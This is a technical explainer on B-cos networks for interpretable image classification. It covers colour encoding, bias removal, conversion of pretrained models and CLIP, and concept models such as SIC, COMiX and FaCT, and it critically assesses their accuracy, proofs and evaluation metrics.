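Larger values of B eventually reduce accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the accuracy of a simple B-cos network was 93.8% at B = 1.25, 93.2% at 2 and 92.4% at 2.5, while its grid scores continued to improve. Most later B-cos networks use B = 2. This seems a reasonable default for concept models too, though the best value for a single concept may differ from the best value for a class logit.

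### Encoding colour and drawing the map

An ordinary network represents a pixel by its red, green and blue values, each between 0 and 1. Black is (0, 0, 0), and because a contribution is a weight times an input, black pixels could never contribute to the recognition of a crow. B-cos networks therefore use six channels:

[r, g, b, 1 − r, 1 − g, 1 − b]

A black pixel becomes (0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1), so its contribution can be large. The extra channels also separate colours that differ only in brightness. The vectors for a dark red, (0.4, 0, 0), and a bright red, (0.8, 0, 0), point in the same direction with three channels but in different directions with six.

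With this encoding, a row of W(x) can be drawn as a coloured image. The procedure of Böhle and colleagues has three steps:

1. Keep only the pixels whose total contribution to the chosen activation is positive.
2. Rescale the two weights for each colour so that they add up to 1. If a pixel's weights are 0.3 for r and 0.1 for 1 − r, its red value becomes 0.75.
3. Make pixels with longer weight vectors more opaque, up to full opacity at the 99.9th percentile.

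The coloured image often looks like a cut-out of the bird, although the procedure copies no colours from the photograph. It is easy to misread because it shows weights instead of contributions and hides every pixel that lowered the activation. To find how much of a "red wing" activation came from the wing, one should add up the contributions of the wing's pixels and use the coloured image only as an illustration.

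Coloured images also help identify what a unit inside the network responds to. In the 87th layer of a B-cos DenseNet-121, Böhle and colleagues found features for bicycle wheels, red bird beaks and faces with headgear. For each feature, they displayed the weights around its strongest activations in many images, and the same object appeared in different sizes and poses. They chose features that contributed strongly to the output and named them by eye, so these examples don't show how many of the layer's features have a clear meaning.

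### Normalisation layers and hidden biases

The 2022 networks had no normalisation layers, which most modern networks need to train well. Such a layer subtracts a mean from its inputs, divides by a standard deviation, multiplies by a learned scale and adds a learned offset. The division and the scale only change the size of the effective weights. The offset is a bias, so Böhle and colleagues removed it when they added these layers.

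If a normalisation layer calculates its mean from the current image, that mean is a weighted sum of the inputs and fits into W(x). But once the network is in use, batch normalisation, the most common type, uses a mean stored during training. This stored mean acts as a bias, so it must be removed too. When Arya and colleagues kept it in a converted ResNet-18, accuracy fell by only half a point, but the grid score dropped from 86.8% to 28.8%. Accuracy would not reveal this mistake, so anyone who builds a B-cos network should check that the contributions add up to the activation.

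A network without bias terms can still learn to create a bias. Some of the networks that Böhle and colleagues trained on ImageNet used the image border, which every photograph has, to add a large positive amount to all class logits. They then used the object's features to subtract from the logits of the wrong classes. As a result, the contribution maps highlighted the photograph's border, even though the contributions were exact.

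Subtracting the average map over all classes removed the border from the explanation. A better fix was to change the training target for each wrong class from 0 to 1/C, where C is the number of classes. With this target and a fixed constant added to every logit, the loss is lowest when a wrong class has a logit of exactly zero, so large negative contributions no longer help reduce it. In a concept model, the same problem may be present if a map repeatedly highlights the image border.

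### Attention in B-cos transformers

An attention layer mixes linear projections of its tokens, called values, using attention weights that depend on the image. For a given image, these weights are fixed, so attention is already dynamic-linear. Böhle and colleagues therefore left the attention calculation unchanged and used a B-cos transform only for the projection that combines its results. They also converted the linear layers between the attention layers to B-cos transforms.

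The pixel contributions in a B-cos transformer don't quite add up to the output, because transformers add a learned vector to each token to mark its position, and part of the output comes from these vectors. Böhle and colleagues found that this did not harm the maps in their experiments, but someone who needs an exact account should subtract the sum of the pixel contributions from the activation and report the difference.

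Attention also makes the credit harder to interpret. Suppose a bird's head causes a later layer to attend to the wing. The wing's pixels receive credit for the information the layer takes from them, but the head receives none for directing attention there, because the map doesn't show its influence on the attention weights. A B-cos transformer also lets every region influence every other, unlike IsoPartFormer, which isolates parts. Its map therefore shows which pixels the values came from, but other pixels may also have affected the output.

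### Accuracy and localisation on ImageNet

The 2022 paper converted four kinds of convolutional network (VGG, ResNet, Inception and DenseNet) and reported ImageNet accuracy similar to the originals'. The 2023 paper covered many more networks, including transformers. The table gives some of its results. The last column shows the grid score of integrated gradients on the ordinary version of each network.

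| B-cos network | ImageNet accuracy | Difference from ordinary version | Grid score of B-cos map | Integrated gradients, ordinary version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 69.0% | −1.4 | 85.6% | 21.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 75.9% | −0.2 | 90.2% | 26.9% |
| DenseNet-121 | 73.6% | −0.8 | 92.1% | 23.0% |
| ResNet-152, longer training | 80.2% | −2.1 | 85.3% | 29.8% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny, longer training | 77.5% | −5.0 | 69.6% | 23.1% |
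| ViT-Ti | 60.0% | −10.3 | 69.8% | 39.8% |
| ViT-B | 74.4% | −0.9 | 74.6% | 42.1% |
| ViT-B with convolutional stem | 77.1% | +0.3 | 86.5% | 42.0% |

The transformer scores come from 2 × 2 grids, where a map spread evenly over the grid would score 25%, so they are not comparable with the scores for convolutional networks.

Converting a typical convolutional network lowered its accuracy by up to two points under standard training. Small transformers lost much more, while large ones lost less than one point. The ConvNeXt networks also did badly, which Böhle and colleagues attribute to a training procedure that other researchers had closely tuned for the ordinary version. Longer training improved accuracy but made the maps worse. For the B-cos ResNet-50, accuracy rose from 75.9% to 79.5% and the grid score fell from 90.2% to 86.2%.

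The grid scores improved because the B-cos network was easier to explain even with a general method, and because W(x) explained it better still. Integrated gradients scored 26.9% on the ordinary ResNet-50 and 57.5% on the B-cos version, while W(x) scored 90.2% on the B-cos version. The convolutional stem, four convolutions that process the image before the transformer, also made a large difference. Böhle and colleagues suggest that attention mixes up unrelated patches less often when it starts from more meaningful features.

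These scores don't show whether a concept map is right. The test checks whether a map identifies which of nine photographs a class depends on, and it uses photographs that the network already classifies correctly and with high confidence. A map could pass by highlighting the whole bird for every concept. The maps also went through a smoothing filter 15 pixels wide before scoring, so the test is a poor measure of fine detail. Showing that a "red wing" map highlights the wing requires testing that concept within a single photograph.

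### Converting a pretrained network

Training a large network from scratch takes a lot of compute, and Arya and colleagues showed that it is often unnecessary. Their method, B-cosification, first rewrites a trained network as a B-cos network with B = 1 and biases, without changing its outputs.

The first layer has to accept six colour channels instead of three. Most networks subtract the average colour of the training images from each pixel and divide by a standard deviation. After this step, the channel for 1 − r is exactly the negative of the channel for r. Halving each original weight and giving the opposite half to the new channel therefore leaves the result unchanged:

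(w / 2) × r′ + (−w / 2) × (−r′) = w × r′

Here r′ is the normalised red value. The network keeps its ReLU activations, which are compatible with dynamic linearity. Its weights can have any length, because the normalisation layers that usually follow would cancel a change in length.

The conversion then sets B to 2, removes all biases and fine-tunes the network for up to 90 epochs. Arya and colleagues also tried raising B gradually, learning B during training and letting the biases decay slowly, but making the changes immediately worked about as well. Removing the biases raised the grid score of a ResNet-18 from 47.2% to 87.6% without loss of accuracy. A ResNet-50 scored about 92.6% with or without biases, so a good grid score doesn't prove that the pixel contributions add up to the whole output.

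Normalising the inputs reintroduces a version of the black-pixel problem. In a converted network, a pixel of exactly average colour has a value of zero in all six channels, so it cannot contribute. The contributions still add up to the activation, but they measure each pixel's departure from the average colour. A greyish bird may therefore score low partly because its colour is close to the average.

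The table compares ImageNet accuracies. The last column shows ordinary networks that received the same additional training as the converted ones.

| Network | Original | B-cos from scratch | Converted | Original with additional training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 69.8% | 68.7% | 71.5% | 71.0% |
| ResNet-50, older weights | 76.1% | 75.9% | 76.5% | 76.8% |
| ResNet-50, newer weights | 80.9% | 75.9% | 77.3% | 77.7% |
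| DenseNet-121 | 74.4% | 73.6% | 76.3% | 76.1% |
| ViT-Ti | 70.3% | 60.0% | 69.3% | 72.1% |
| ViT-B | 75.3% | 74.4% | 75.3% | 75.8% |
| ViT-L with convolutional stem | 77.9% | 77.8% | 77.1% | 77.6% |

Converted networks were more accurate than B-cos networks trained from scratch in ten of twelve cases, and by 2.5 points on average across all twelve. In those ten cases, they reached the accuracy of the networks trained from scratch 5.2 times faster on average. Their grid scores were about as good. Some converted networks also beat the originals, but additional training explains most of that advantage, since ordinary networks given the same training beat the converted ones in ten of the twelve cases.

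The B-cos layers account for only about 0.4 of the 3.6 points that the ResNet-50 with newer weights loses after conversion, because the ordinary network also fell, to 77.7%, under the same fine-tuning. The original training was longer and used stronger augmentation (random changes to the training images), and the simpler fine-tuning probably undid some of its benefit. Someone who converts a strong network should therefore fine-tune it with a procedure as good as the one used to train it.

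Each conversion took one to two days on four graphics cards, or eight for transformers. A university group with suitable training images could therefore do one.

### Converting CLIP

CLIP maps images and texts to vectors in the same space, so it can score a photograph against a phrase such as "a photo of a cow". Arya and colleagues converted a CLIP model with a ResNet-50 backbone to a B-cos model by training it to reproduce the original's image vectors. The converted model's similarity score for an image and any phrase can be broken down into pixel contributions, which makes the model a possible source of named concepts without concept labels.

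The conversion preserved broad categories better than fine distinctions. The table shows how accurately the models classify images from class names alone, after conversion with ImageNet photographs.

| Dataset | Original CLIP | Converted CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 60% | 59% |
| Pets | 86% | 83% |
| Flowers | 66% | 58% |
| Car models | 54% | 37% |
| Traffic signs | 35% | 21% |

Training instead on CC3M, a collection of captioned web images, restored accuracy on traffic signs to 32% but lowered it on ImageNet to 52%. Because accuracy clearly depends on the training images, a bird project would probably need bird photographs. Training a new linear classifier on each dataset narrowed the gap for car models to 80% for the original model and 71% for the converted one, so the converted model still contained much of the relevant information.

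As with other concept activations, the pixel map depended on which number Arya and colleagues explained. CLIP combines all positions of its last feature map into one image vector, and the pixel map for that vector's similarity to a phrase spread widely over the image. When they explained only the position most similar to the phrase, the pixel map concentrated on the object. They also averaged the positions, weighting each by its cosine similarity raised to a power p. With p = 19, a position with a similarity of 0.3 counts more than 2,000 times as much as one with 0.2.

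On photographs with annotated objects, the spread-out maps localised the objects better than Grad-CAM did on the original CLIP, and high powers improved them further. But the sharper maps explain a number that CLIP doesn't use to classify the image. A concept model that computes its score from the full image vector should show the spread-out map. It should show the sharper map only if it also uses the best position in its decision.

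### B-cos networks in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have since built concept and prototype models on B-cos layers, including FaCT, SIC and COMiX. A 2025 project converted pretrained language models into B-cos models, and *B-cos GNNs* (Groß, Solanki and Wolf, 2026) applied the transform to graph networks, which process nodes joined by edges, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule.

A graph network updates each node using information from its neighbours. Groß and colleagues found that the network's output remains an exact sum of node contributions if it adds up this information and uses B-cos transforms for all its non-linear steps. Explaining one graph took about a millisecond, compared with 61 to 78 milliseconds for integrated gradients. With this design, the F1 score fell from 0.80 to 0.72 and from 0.79 to 0.73 on two chemical datasets, but rose from 0.86 to 0.93 on handwritten digits.

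The digit experiment comes closest to tracing concepts in images. Each image was a graph of small patches, and the explanation was supposed to select the patches that make up the digit. The overlap between the selected and correct patches, divided by the combined area of both sets, was 0.91 for the B-cos network and 0.63 for integrated gradients. However, the correct set was every patch that was not black, so a map that marked all of those patches would score 1, whatever the network had used. Groß and colleagues acknowledge that this overlap measures plausibility, and they rely on the exact sum for faithfulness.

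In the chemical graphs, the atoms' contributions can also fail to add up to the full output. Where bonds had features, the network added them to the information from neighbouring atoms, but the maps assigned contributions only to atoms. The bonds' share of the output therefore belongs to no atom, much as the position vectors' share belongs to no pixel in a B-cos transformer.

In a comparison by Tomczyk and colleagues, a B-cos ViT-B reached 75.1% on CUB, a bird recognition dataset, while their own IsoPartFormer reached 90.7% with a backbone of the same size. The B-cos network also did poorly on aircraft (59.2%) and car models (72.7%).

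But this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of B-cos layers. Tomczyk and colleagues say they trained all competitors with "their official code and backbones". They don't specify in the main text which pretrained weights the B-cos network used or how much of it they fine-tuned. The B-cos transformers from the 2023 paper were trained on ImageNet alone, while IsoPartFormer starts from DINOv2, a transformer pretrained without labels on many more images.

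The results on other datasets suggest that pretraining explains much of the gap. The B-cos network reached 89.2% on Stanford Dogs and 90.7% on PartImageNet, ahead of the six other competitors in their original form. Both datasets take their images from ImageNet. On ImageNet itself, a B-cos ViT-B trained from scratch was less than one point behind an ordinary ViT-B trained the same way. Measuring how much B-cos layers reduce accuracy on CUB would require comparing two networks with the same pretraining and fine-tuning, one with B-cos layers and one without. Without that comparison, the 75.1% result describes one setup and doesn't establish a limit for B-cos networks on birds.

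## Building concept and prototype models on B-cos layers

In a B-cos backbone, each entry of the feature map is an exact sum of pixel contributions. A concept model then applies further steps, such as comparing feature vectors with prototypes or rewriting them as dictionary entries. The pixel contributions add up to the concept activation only if these steps are also dynamic-linear and add no constants.

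### Why squared distance leaves a remainder

ProtoPNet's comparison doesn't meet this condition. It uses the squared distance between a feature vector z and a prototype p, which has three terms when written out:

‖z − p‖² = z · z − 2 p · z + p · p

The terms z · z and −2 p · z are both weights multiplied by z, so they can be traced to pixels. The term p · p doesn't contain z, so it can't be traced to the photograph's pixels. For z = (2, 1) and p = (1, 2), the distance is 5 − 8 + 5 = 2. The photograph's pixels contribute 5 − 8 = −3, and the constant p · p adds 5.

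Spreading the 5 over the pixels would correct the total, but the network's computation gives no basis for choosing how to spread it. A user could also explain how the distance differs from that of a zero feature vector, whose distance from p is 5. The pixel contributions add up to this difference of −3. But ProtoPNet turns the distance into a similarity with a logarithm, and the logarithm of a sum doesn't split into one term per pixel.

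A dot product avoids the problem. For the same vectors, p · z is 4, and each entry contributes 2. Cosine similarity divides this by the lengths of both vectors, which gives 0.8, with 0.4 from each entry. The length of z depends on the image, but dividing by it only rescales the weights. The table shows whether common steps meet the condition.

| Step | Dynamic-linear? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Dot product with a prototype | Yes | The prototype supplies the weights |
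| Cosine similarity | Yes | The length of z only rescales the weights |
| ReLU, or keeping the k largest entries | Yes | Multiplies each entry by 1 or 0 |
| Maximum over grid positions | Yes | Weight 1 at the best position, 0 elsewhere |
| Squared distance | No | Adds p · p |
| Softmax, which turns scores into probabilities | No | Gives positive outputs even for zero inputs |
| SAE with biases | No | Adds learned constants |

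The contributions to a cosine similarity can add up to it exactly and still miss an entry that lowers it. With p = (1, 0), the vector (1, 0) has a similarity of 1 and the vector (1, 1) has a similarity of 0.71. The second entry lowers the similarity by 0.29, but its contribution is zero because its weight is zero. A branch in front of a bird could therefore weaken a match without appearing on the map.

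### SIC: comparing a photograph with training images

Wolf, Kavak and colleagues (2025), in *SIC*, replaced the usual classification layer of a B-cos network with comparisons to training images. Wolf had also led the work on ProtoPNet's heatmaps in *Keep the Faith*. SIC classifies a photograph in four steps:

1. A B-cos backbone and a projection layer turn the whole photograph into one vector f of 128 numbers, and ReLU sets the negative ones to zero.
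2. SIC retrieves the support vectors of each class. In the experiments there are three per class, and each is the vector of one training image.
3. It computes the B-cos similarity between f and each support vector, using the support vector as the weights.
4. It divides the similarities by a constant τ, called the temperature, and adds them up for each class.

The logit of a class with support vectors v₁, v₂ and v₃ is therefore:

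logit = b + Σ sim(f, vᵢ) / τ

During training, SIC draws random training images as support vectors. After each epoch, it clusters the vectors of each class and takes the training vector closest to each cluster's centre as a support vector. ProtoPNet also ties each prototype to a training image, but only to one grid position in it. A SIC support vector describes an entire image, so only the pixel maps can show which part matters.

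The explanation shows the three similarities and a contribution map for each support image and for the new photograph. In one example from Pascal VOC, a dataset of everyday scenes with several labels per image, the logit for "cat" was only just high enough. The maps for the support images highlighted both of a cat's eyes, but the new photograph showed only one. For "monitor", one support image had large contributions from the keyboard as well as the screen, so the network had probably learned that the two appear together.

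The constant b isn't assigned to any pixel, so the pixel contributions add up to the logit minus b. Because b is the same for every class, it can't change which class ranks highest. But on Pascal VOC the network predicts separately whether each class is present, so b affects the result. An explanation should display b alongside the map.

Wolf and colleagues also offer proofs that SIC's maps satisfy six axioms, including completeness, but they treat the matrix W(x) as fixed. Completeness concerns only one image, so that proof works, apart from b. Implementation invariance requires two networks with identical outputs to have identical maps. Wolf and colleagues infer that the matrices are equal because the outputs are, which doesn't follow when the matrix depends on the image. For example, the B-cos unit in the previous section had two exact divisions of the same output, one from its effective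 weights and one from its gradient. The sensitivity proof has a similar gap, because they change one input and assume that the contributions of the others stay the same.

### SIC's accuracy and what its maps revealed

The table compares SIC with other networks on Pascal VOC, Stanford Dogs (120 breeds), and RSNA, a set of chest X-rays with and without lung opacity. The comparisons on the first two datasets use a ResNet-50, and the one on RSNA uses a DenseNet-121.

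| Dataset | Ordinary network | B-cos network | SIC | ProtoPNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal VOC | 96.7% | 96.9% | 97.0% | 89.3% |
| Stanford Dogs | 87.2% | 85.5% | 83.5% | 49.2% |
| RSNA | 79.8% | 78.7% | 79.1% | 78.7% |

SIC matched the B-cos network except on dogs, where it scored two points lower. ProtoPNet's 49.2% came from its default training recipe, and better settings might have raised it considerably. The RSNA results are hard to judge because Wolf and colleagues describe the measure only as "(balanced) accuracy". About 77.5% of the test X-rays show no opacity, so if these are plain accuracies, all four networks did little better than always answering "no opacity".

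SIC scored 0.72 on the FunnyBirds part-removal test, which was also used for ConEx. A B-cos network without support vectors scored 0.69, and ProtoPNet scored 0.24. BagNet, which limits each score to a small patch, did slightly better than SIC at 0.76. SIC's score corresponds to an average rank correlation of 0.44. It may be modest partly because the test adds up the contributions within each part without adjusting for the part's size, so a large tail can outrank a small but decisive beak.

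The maps also revealed problems in training. In early experiments, the corners of support images had negative contributions, which reduced the similarities. Wolf and colleagues concluded that the temperature was too low, and raising it helped. On RSNA, one support vector drew on nearly the whole X-ray and lay very close to a support vector of the opposite class. The network had not separated the two classes well, and its accuracy alone would not have shown where the problem was.

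### COMiX: matching one feature at a time

*COMiX* (Sivaprasad, Kangin and colleagues, 2025) also compares a photograph with training images, but it matches individual features instead of whole vectors. It first finds the training image whose feature vector is closest to the photograph's and uses that image's label as a provisional class, or pseudo-label. It then selects the M features that give the most information about whether an image belongs to that class. For each selected feature, it finds the K training images with the closest values and counts each image's label as a vote. The class with the most votes is the prediction.

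For every match, the user sees a map of the feature in the new photograph and a map of the same feature in the training image. In one example, the matches for a photograph of a Bombay cat were seven Bombay cats and one boxer dog, so the user could examine what the cat had in common with the boxer.

The matching distance compares the feature's value in the new photograph with its value in the training image. Each value is an exact sum over the pixels of its own image, so the distance leaves no untraceable constant. The decision itself is a count of votes, so it doesn't divide into pixel contributions.

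Two images can have the same feature value for different reasons. A "beak" feature might have a value of 3 because of a beak in one photograph and a pointed leaf in another. COMiX would match them because it compares only the values, and the user would have to notice the difference on the maps.

The pseudo-label is a more serious limitation. It determines which features can vote, but it comes from the full feature vector, which the explanation doesn't show. Sivaprasad and colleagues acknowledge this. They also prove that identical explanations imply identical predictions, but only when every vote agrees with the pseudo-label. The proof therefore doesn't cover the Bombay cat, where one vote went to a dog.

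On uncropped CUB photographs, COMiX reached 73.8% accuracy with a ResNet-34 and 76.1% with a DenseNet-161. The B-cos networks without matching reached 74.3% and 76.1%, and the ordinary networks reached 76.0% and 80.0%. The gap was larger with a transformer, where COMiX reached 74.1%, compared with 79.2% for the B-cos transformer and 79.0% for a simple vote among the three nearest training images. Comparing single features instead of whole vectors seems to have lowered accuracy by about five points. On ImageNet, COMiX reached 74.3% and the B-cos transformer reached 77.8%.

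COMiX scored 0.74 on the insertion test, above the 0.49 of the best of six earlier attribution methods. On the deletion test, where lower is better, it had the worst score, 0.121, compared with 0.110 for the best method. The other methods' scores came from an earlier paper, so differences between the networks may explain part of both gaps.

### FaCT: a dictionary inside the network

FaCT, by Parchami-Araghi and colleagues, learns concepts without labels and shares them across all classes. It freezes the weights of a B-cos network trained on ImageNet and inserts a TopK SAE after one of the network's layers. At every grid position, the SAE's encoder turns the feature vector into 8,192 or 16,384 concept activations, sets the negative ones to zero and keeps only the largest few, usually 16 or 32. The decoder then rebuilds the feature vector from the remaining activations.

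The later layers receive only the rebuilt vectors, so all the information in the prediction has passed through the concepts. Usually, when an SAE is used, the original features still produce the prediction, so anything the SAE fails to rebuild can influence the class without appearing in any concept.

Neither the encoder nor the decoder has biases. An ordinary SAE subtracts a learned vector from the features before encoding them, so its activations would include a part that didn't come from any pixel.

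### From pixels to concepts and from concepts to a class

The first derivation traces a concept to the pixels. For a given image x, the backbone's features are F = W(x)x. The encoder multiplies them by its weights E, and the selection of positive, large activations is a matrix S of ones and zeros. The concept activations U are therefore:

U = S E F = [S E W(x)] x

The matrix in square brackets contains each pixel's weight for each concept. FaCT sums a concept's activations over all grid positions, and the pixel contributions add up to this total. Summing worked badly for ProtoPNet's similarities in the earlier example because 48 weak matches outweighed the good one. In FaCT, the selection removes most weak activations, so the sum can include both wings of a bird without adding small activations from everywhere else.

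The second derivation starts from the concepts. The decoder multiplies U by its dictionary D to rebuild the features, F′ = DU. The later layers are also B-cos layers, so for this image they apply a set of weights w to F′:

logit = w F′ = [w D] U

Each concept's contribution to the class is its activation times its weight in the square brackets, summed over the grid positions. These contributions add up to the logit.

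A small example shows both steps. Suppose an image has two pixels with values 2 and 1, and the feature map has one position with two entries. The backbone's effective weights for this image are (2, 1) and (0.5, 2), so the features are (5, 3). The encoder has three concepts, with weights (1, −1), (0, 1) and (−1, 1).

| Concept | Activation | From the first pixel | From the second pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
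| A | 5 − 3 = 2 | 3 | −1 |
| B | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| C | −5 + 3 = −2, set to 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the dictionary, concept A is the vector (1, 0) and concept B is (0.9, 1). With coefficients of 2 for A and 3 for B, the rebuilt features are 2 × (1, 0) + 3 × (0.9, 1) = (4.7, 3). If the later layers apply the weights (1, 0.5), the logit is 4.7 + 1.5 = 6.2. Concept A contributes 2 × 1 = 2 and concept B contributes 3 × (0.9 + 0.5) = 4.2, which add up to the logit.

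The rebuilt features differ slightly from the original (5, 3). FaCT predicts from the rebuilt features, so its explanation is exact for its own prediction. The explanation would not be exact for the original B-cos network, whose logit also depends on the missing 0.3. Someone auditing a B-cos network already in use would have to report that difference or replace the network with FaCT.

Combining the two derivations also traces a concept's contribution to the class back to the pixels. The resulting map can differ from the map of the concept's activation, because the later layers may weight some grid positions more than others. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues saw no clear difference in practice and show the activation map. With SAEs at two layers, the same calculation links early concepts to late ones. In one photograph of a school bus, an early "curve" concept contributed 2.9% of a late "wheel"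 concept's activation.

FaCT also works with transformers, although the earlier caveat about position vectors applies to them.

### Accuracy and the concepts that never switch off

Passing everything through the concepts lowered ImageNet accuracy by less than 3 points in a ResNet-50, a DenseNet-121 and a small transformer. The drop depends on how many concepts the SAE may use, and early layers need more active concepts per image than late layers to reach the same accuracy. On CUB, a ResNet-34 lost less than 1 point. The DenseNet-121 processed 50,000 images in 108 to 112 seconds with the SAE and 104 seconds without it.

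Parchami-Araghi and colleagues tested the link from concepts to classes by deleting concepts from an image's representation, largest contribution first. On 400 ImageNet photographs, they recorded the top logit and the accuracy after each deletion. Both fell faster than with rankings based on gradients or on Sobol indices, which estimate importance from many random deletions. The advantage was largest in early layers. Sobol indices also needed more than 32,000 forward passes per image, while FaCT's contributions follow directly from the network's weights for that image.

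In an early layer, deleting only a few concepts made accuracy collapse. These concepts were active in every photograph, and Parchami-Araghi and colleagues suspect that they represent the average feature vector, which the SAE needs to rebuild any image. When the researchers protected these concepts from deletion, accuracy no longer collapsed, but FaCT's ranking still did better than the others.

An ordinary SAE would store such an average in its bias. Without a bias, the SAE seems to have learned a substitute, as some B-cos networks did from the image border. The sum remains exact, but part of the logit goes to concepts that are active in every image and probably have no visual meaning. A user should therefore check how often a concept is active before interpreting its contribution.

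The deletion experiment doesn't test the pixel maps, because it removes concepts and never changes the image.

### How large the concepts are

Many earlier methods assume that a concept is a small patch or an object part. FaCT doesn't assume this, so Parchami-Araghi and colleagues measured the size of its concepts. For each image, they counted how many of the highest-scoring pixels it took to cover 80% of a concept's positive contributions, then averaged the counts over the dataset.

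Concept sizes varied widely in every architecture and layer examined. "Fox head" and "animal eyes" were small, while "fur" and "wooden texture" were large. Size wasn't tied to depth, since a late layer contained the small "bike helmet" concept and an early transformer layer contained "wooden texture". Some concepts belonged to one or two classes and others appeared in many. A display that draws the same small box for every concept would misrepresent the large ones.

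The measure describes how concentrated the map is, not how much of the image can affect the concept. It ignores negative contributions, so it would count only one pixel for concept A in the small example, even though the other pixel lowered the concept's activation by 1. It also leaves out the last 20% of the positive contributions, which can cover a large area.

### Where the maps helped people

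In a study with 38 volunteers, Parchami-Araghi and colleagues tested whether people could find meaning in FaCT's concepts. They drew 100 early and 100 late concepts at random from a DenseNet-121 and showed the ten images that most activated each one. Participants rated how interpretable the concepts were from 1 to 5. They also rated 60 individual channels of the B-cos network for comparison, and found FaCT's concepts much easier to interpret.

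Each FaCT concept had one version with contribution maps and one without, and no participant saw both. The maps helped most with early concepts, raising their average rating by about 0.5. The largest gains were for visual patterns that are hard to guess from whole photographs. For example, ten photographs that contain a similar curve look unrelated until a map marks it. A concept for upward curves gained 2.5 points, and one for plain backgrounds gained 3.

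The size of this effect is uncertain. The published comparison covers concepts whose ratings averaged 2.5 or less without maps. Concepts selected for low ratings tend to get higher ones from a new group of people anyway, so part of the gain may not come from the maps. There were ten groups, so only about four people rated each version, and the largest individual gains could easily be partly due to chance.

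The ratings also can't show that the maps were right, because the maps were compared only with having no map. A plausible but wrong map might have raised the ratings too.

### The C²-score

To test whether a concept marks the same thing in different images, researchers can compare its maps with human annotations of object parts. But many of FaCT's concepts have no matching annotations. PartImageNet, for example, has no labels for grass or helmets. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues therefore proposed the concept consistency score (C²-score), which uses DINOv2 features instead of annotations.

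For each image, DINOv2 produces a feature vector at every patch, and a second network, LoftUp, enlarges these to pixel resolution. The score averages the vectors over the image, weighting each pixel by its share of the concept's map. The resulting vector e describes what the map highlights. The score then compares these vectors across images:

consistency = Σ S(I) × S(J) × cos(e(I), e(J))

The sum runs over all ordered pairs of different images I and J. S(I) is the concept's activation in image I divided by its total activation over all images. The C²-score is the average consistency of all concepts minus the consistency of random maps.

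Subtracting the consistency of random maps corrects for differences between the sets of images. Random maps had a consistency of 0.0005 over all of ImageNet, but reached 0.40 within a single class, because photographs of the same class look alike wherever the map points. Without the subtraction, a method with separate concepts for each class would get much of its score from this similarity. However, the subtraction also limits such a method to a score of about 0.6, while a method with shared concepts can approach 1.

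| Network and layer | B-cos channels | FaCT concepts |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, last block, ImageNet | 0.09 | 0.37 |
| DenseNet-121, third block, ImageNet | 0.11 | 0.39 |
| ResNet-34, third block, CUB | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| ResNet-34, last block, CUB | 0.32 | 0.58 |

FaCT's concepts were more consistent than the network's own channels in each case. Its ImageNet concepts also scored higher for consistency than those of two earlier methods, CRAFT and concept relevance propagation. The score's ranking of the late concepts correlated positively with each of the 38 volunteers' ratings, and the correlation was above 0.4 for 33 of them.

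### What DINOv2 can and can't judge

The C²-score counts two regions as similar if DINOv2 gives them similar features. If DINOv2 responds weakly to some property, such as the direction of a curve, a concept that detects it reliably could still get a low score. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues leave open how well DINOv2 handles different kinds of concepts. The results also depend on the enlargement step. LoftUp gave unrelated pixels somewhat similar features, so the researchers had to subtract the average feature vector first. Scores computed with another model or enlargement method may not be comparable.

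A map can also be consistently wrong. If a concept responds to birds' wings but its map always highlights their heads, the concept would still score well because the heads would have similar DINOv2 features. Conversely, a concept that responds to both feathers and foliage would score poorly even with a perfect map. The score depends on both the concept and its map, so a high score doesn't establish that the map shows the pixels the network used.

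*CFM* (2026) presents another concept model for images. Its maps show the concept activation of each patch, with no backward pass to the pixels. Its C²-score was about as good as that of MSAE, an SAE method whose concepts the comparison traced to pixels with layer-wise relevance propagation, so a good C²-score evidently doesn't require a pixel trace.

### A basketball photograph classified as volleyball

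Parchami-Araghi and colleagues use one mistake to show what shared concepts add to a pixel map. A DenseNet-121 with FaCT classified a photograph of basketball as volleyball, and the ordinary B-cos maps for the two classes didn't explain the error.

They calculated each concept's contribution to both logits and examined the concepts among the top twelve for each. Four contributed to both classes: a ball, jerseys, a person in a sports shirt, and limbs. One other concept contributed only to volleyball, and another only to basketball. The maps showed where each concept appeared in the photograph, and the training or test images that activated a concept most strongly gave an idea of its meaning. For the jersey concept, these images included players of both sports.

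An automatic naming method gave the ball concept the name "balls" and the jersey concept "jerseys", but it named the sports shirt "rugby" and the limbs "flexible". These were the best of three suggestions for each concept, so the names need checking even when the contributions are exact.

The shared concepts explain why both logits were high, but not why volleyball's was higher. If the ball contributed 2 to each logit, it didn't affect which class won. Volleyball's lead is the sum of the differences between each concept's contributions to the two logits. The published example gives each contribution as a percentage of the positive total for its own class, so the percentages can't be subtracted directly. Someone investigating a mistake should calculate the differences from the original amounts, then delete the concept with the largest difference and see whether the prediction changes.

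CRAFT makes this calculation difficult because it learns separate concepts for each class. For the same photograph, it found one floor concept for basketball and another for volleyball, with no link between them.

### Choosing between the designs

The table compares the three designs. Accuracy is relative to the B-cos network with the same backbone.

| | SIC | COMiX | FaCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept | Similarity to a training image | One feature of the last layer | One SAE entry |
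| Pixels to concept | Exact sum | Exact sum, in both images | Exact sum |
| Concept to class | Exact sum plus a constant | Count of votes | Exact sum |
| Training | Whole network | B-cos network only; fine-tuning is optional | SAE only, on a frozen network |
| Change in accuracy | −2.1 points on dogs, about 0 on Pascal VOC | 0 to −0.5 on CUB with convolutional networks, −5.1 with a transformer | Less than −3 on ImageNet |
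| Extra work | New support vectors after every epoch | Search through the training images for each prediction | SAE training, then 4% to 8% longer inference |

SIC suits tasks with few classes, where a user can inspect every support image before relying on the network. Wolf and colleagues note that finding the support vectors takes more computation as the number of classes grows. Users can replace COMiX's reference images without retraining, so a hospital could use cases that its own doctors have confirmed. COMiX reached 70.0% on CUB without fine-tuning on birds.

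FaCT is the most practical choice when there are many classes or the B-cos network is already trained. Its concepts are less stable than its arithmetic, though. Dictionaries learned by SAEs that kept different numbers of activations had a similarity of 0.70 to 0.76, where 1 means identical, so another training run could divide the same evidence into somewhat different concepts.

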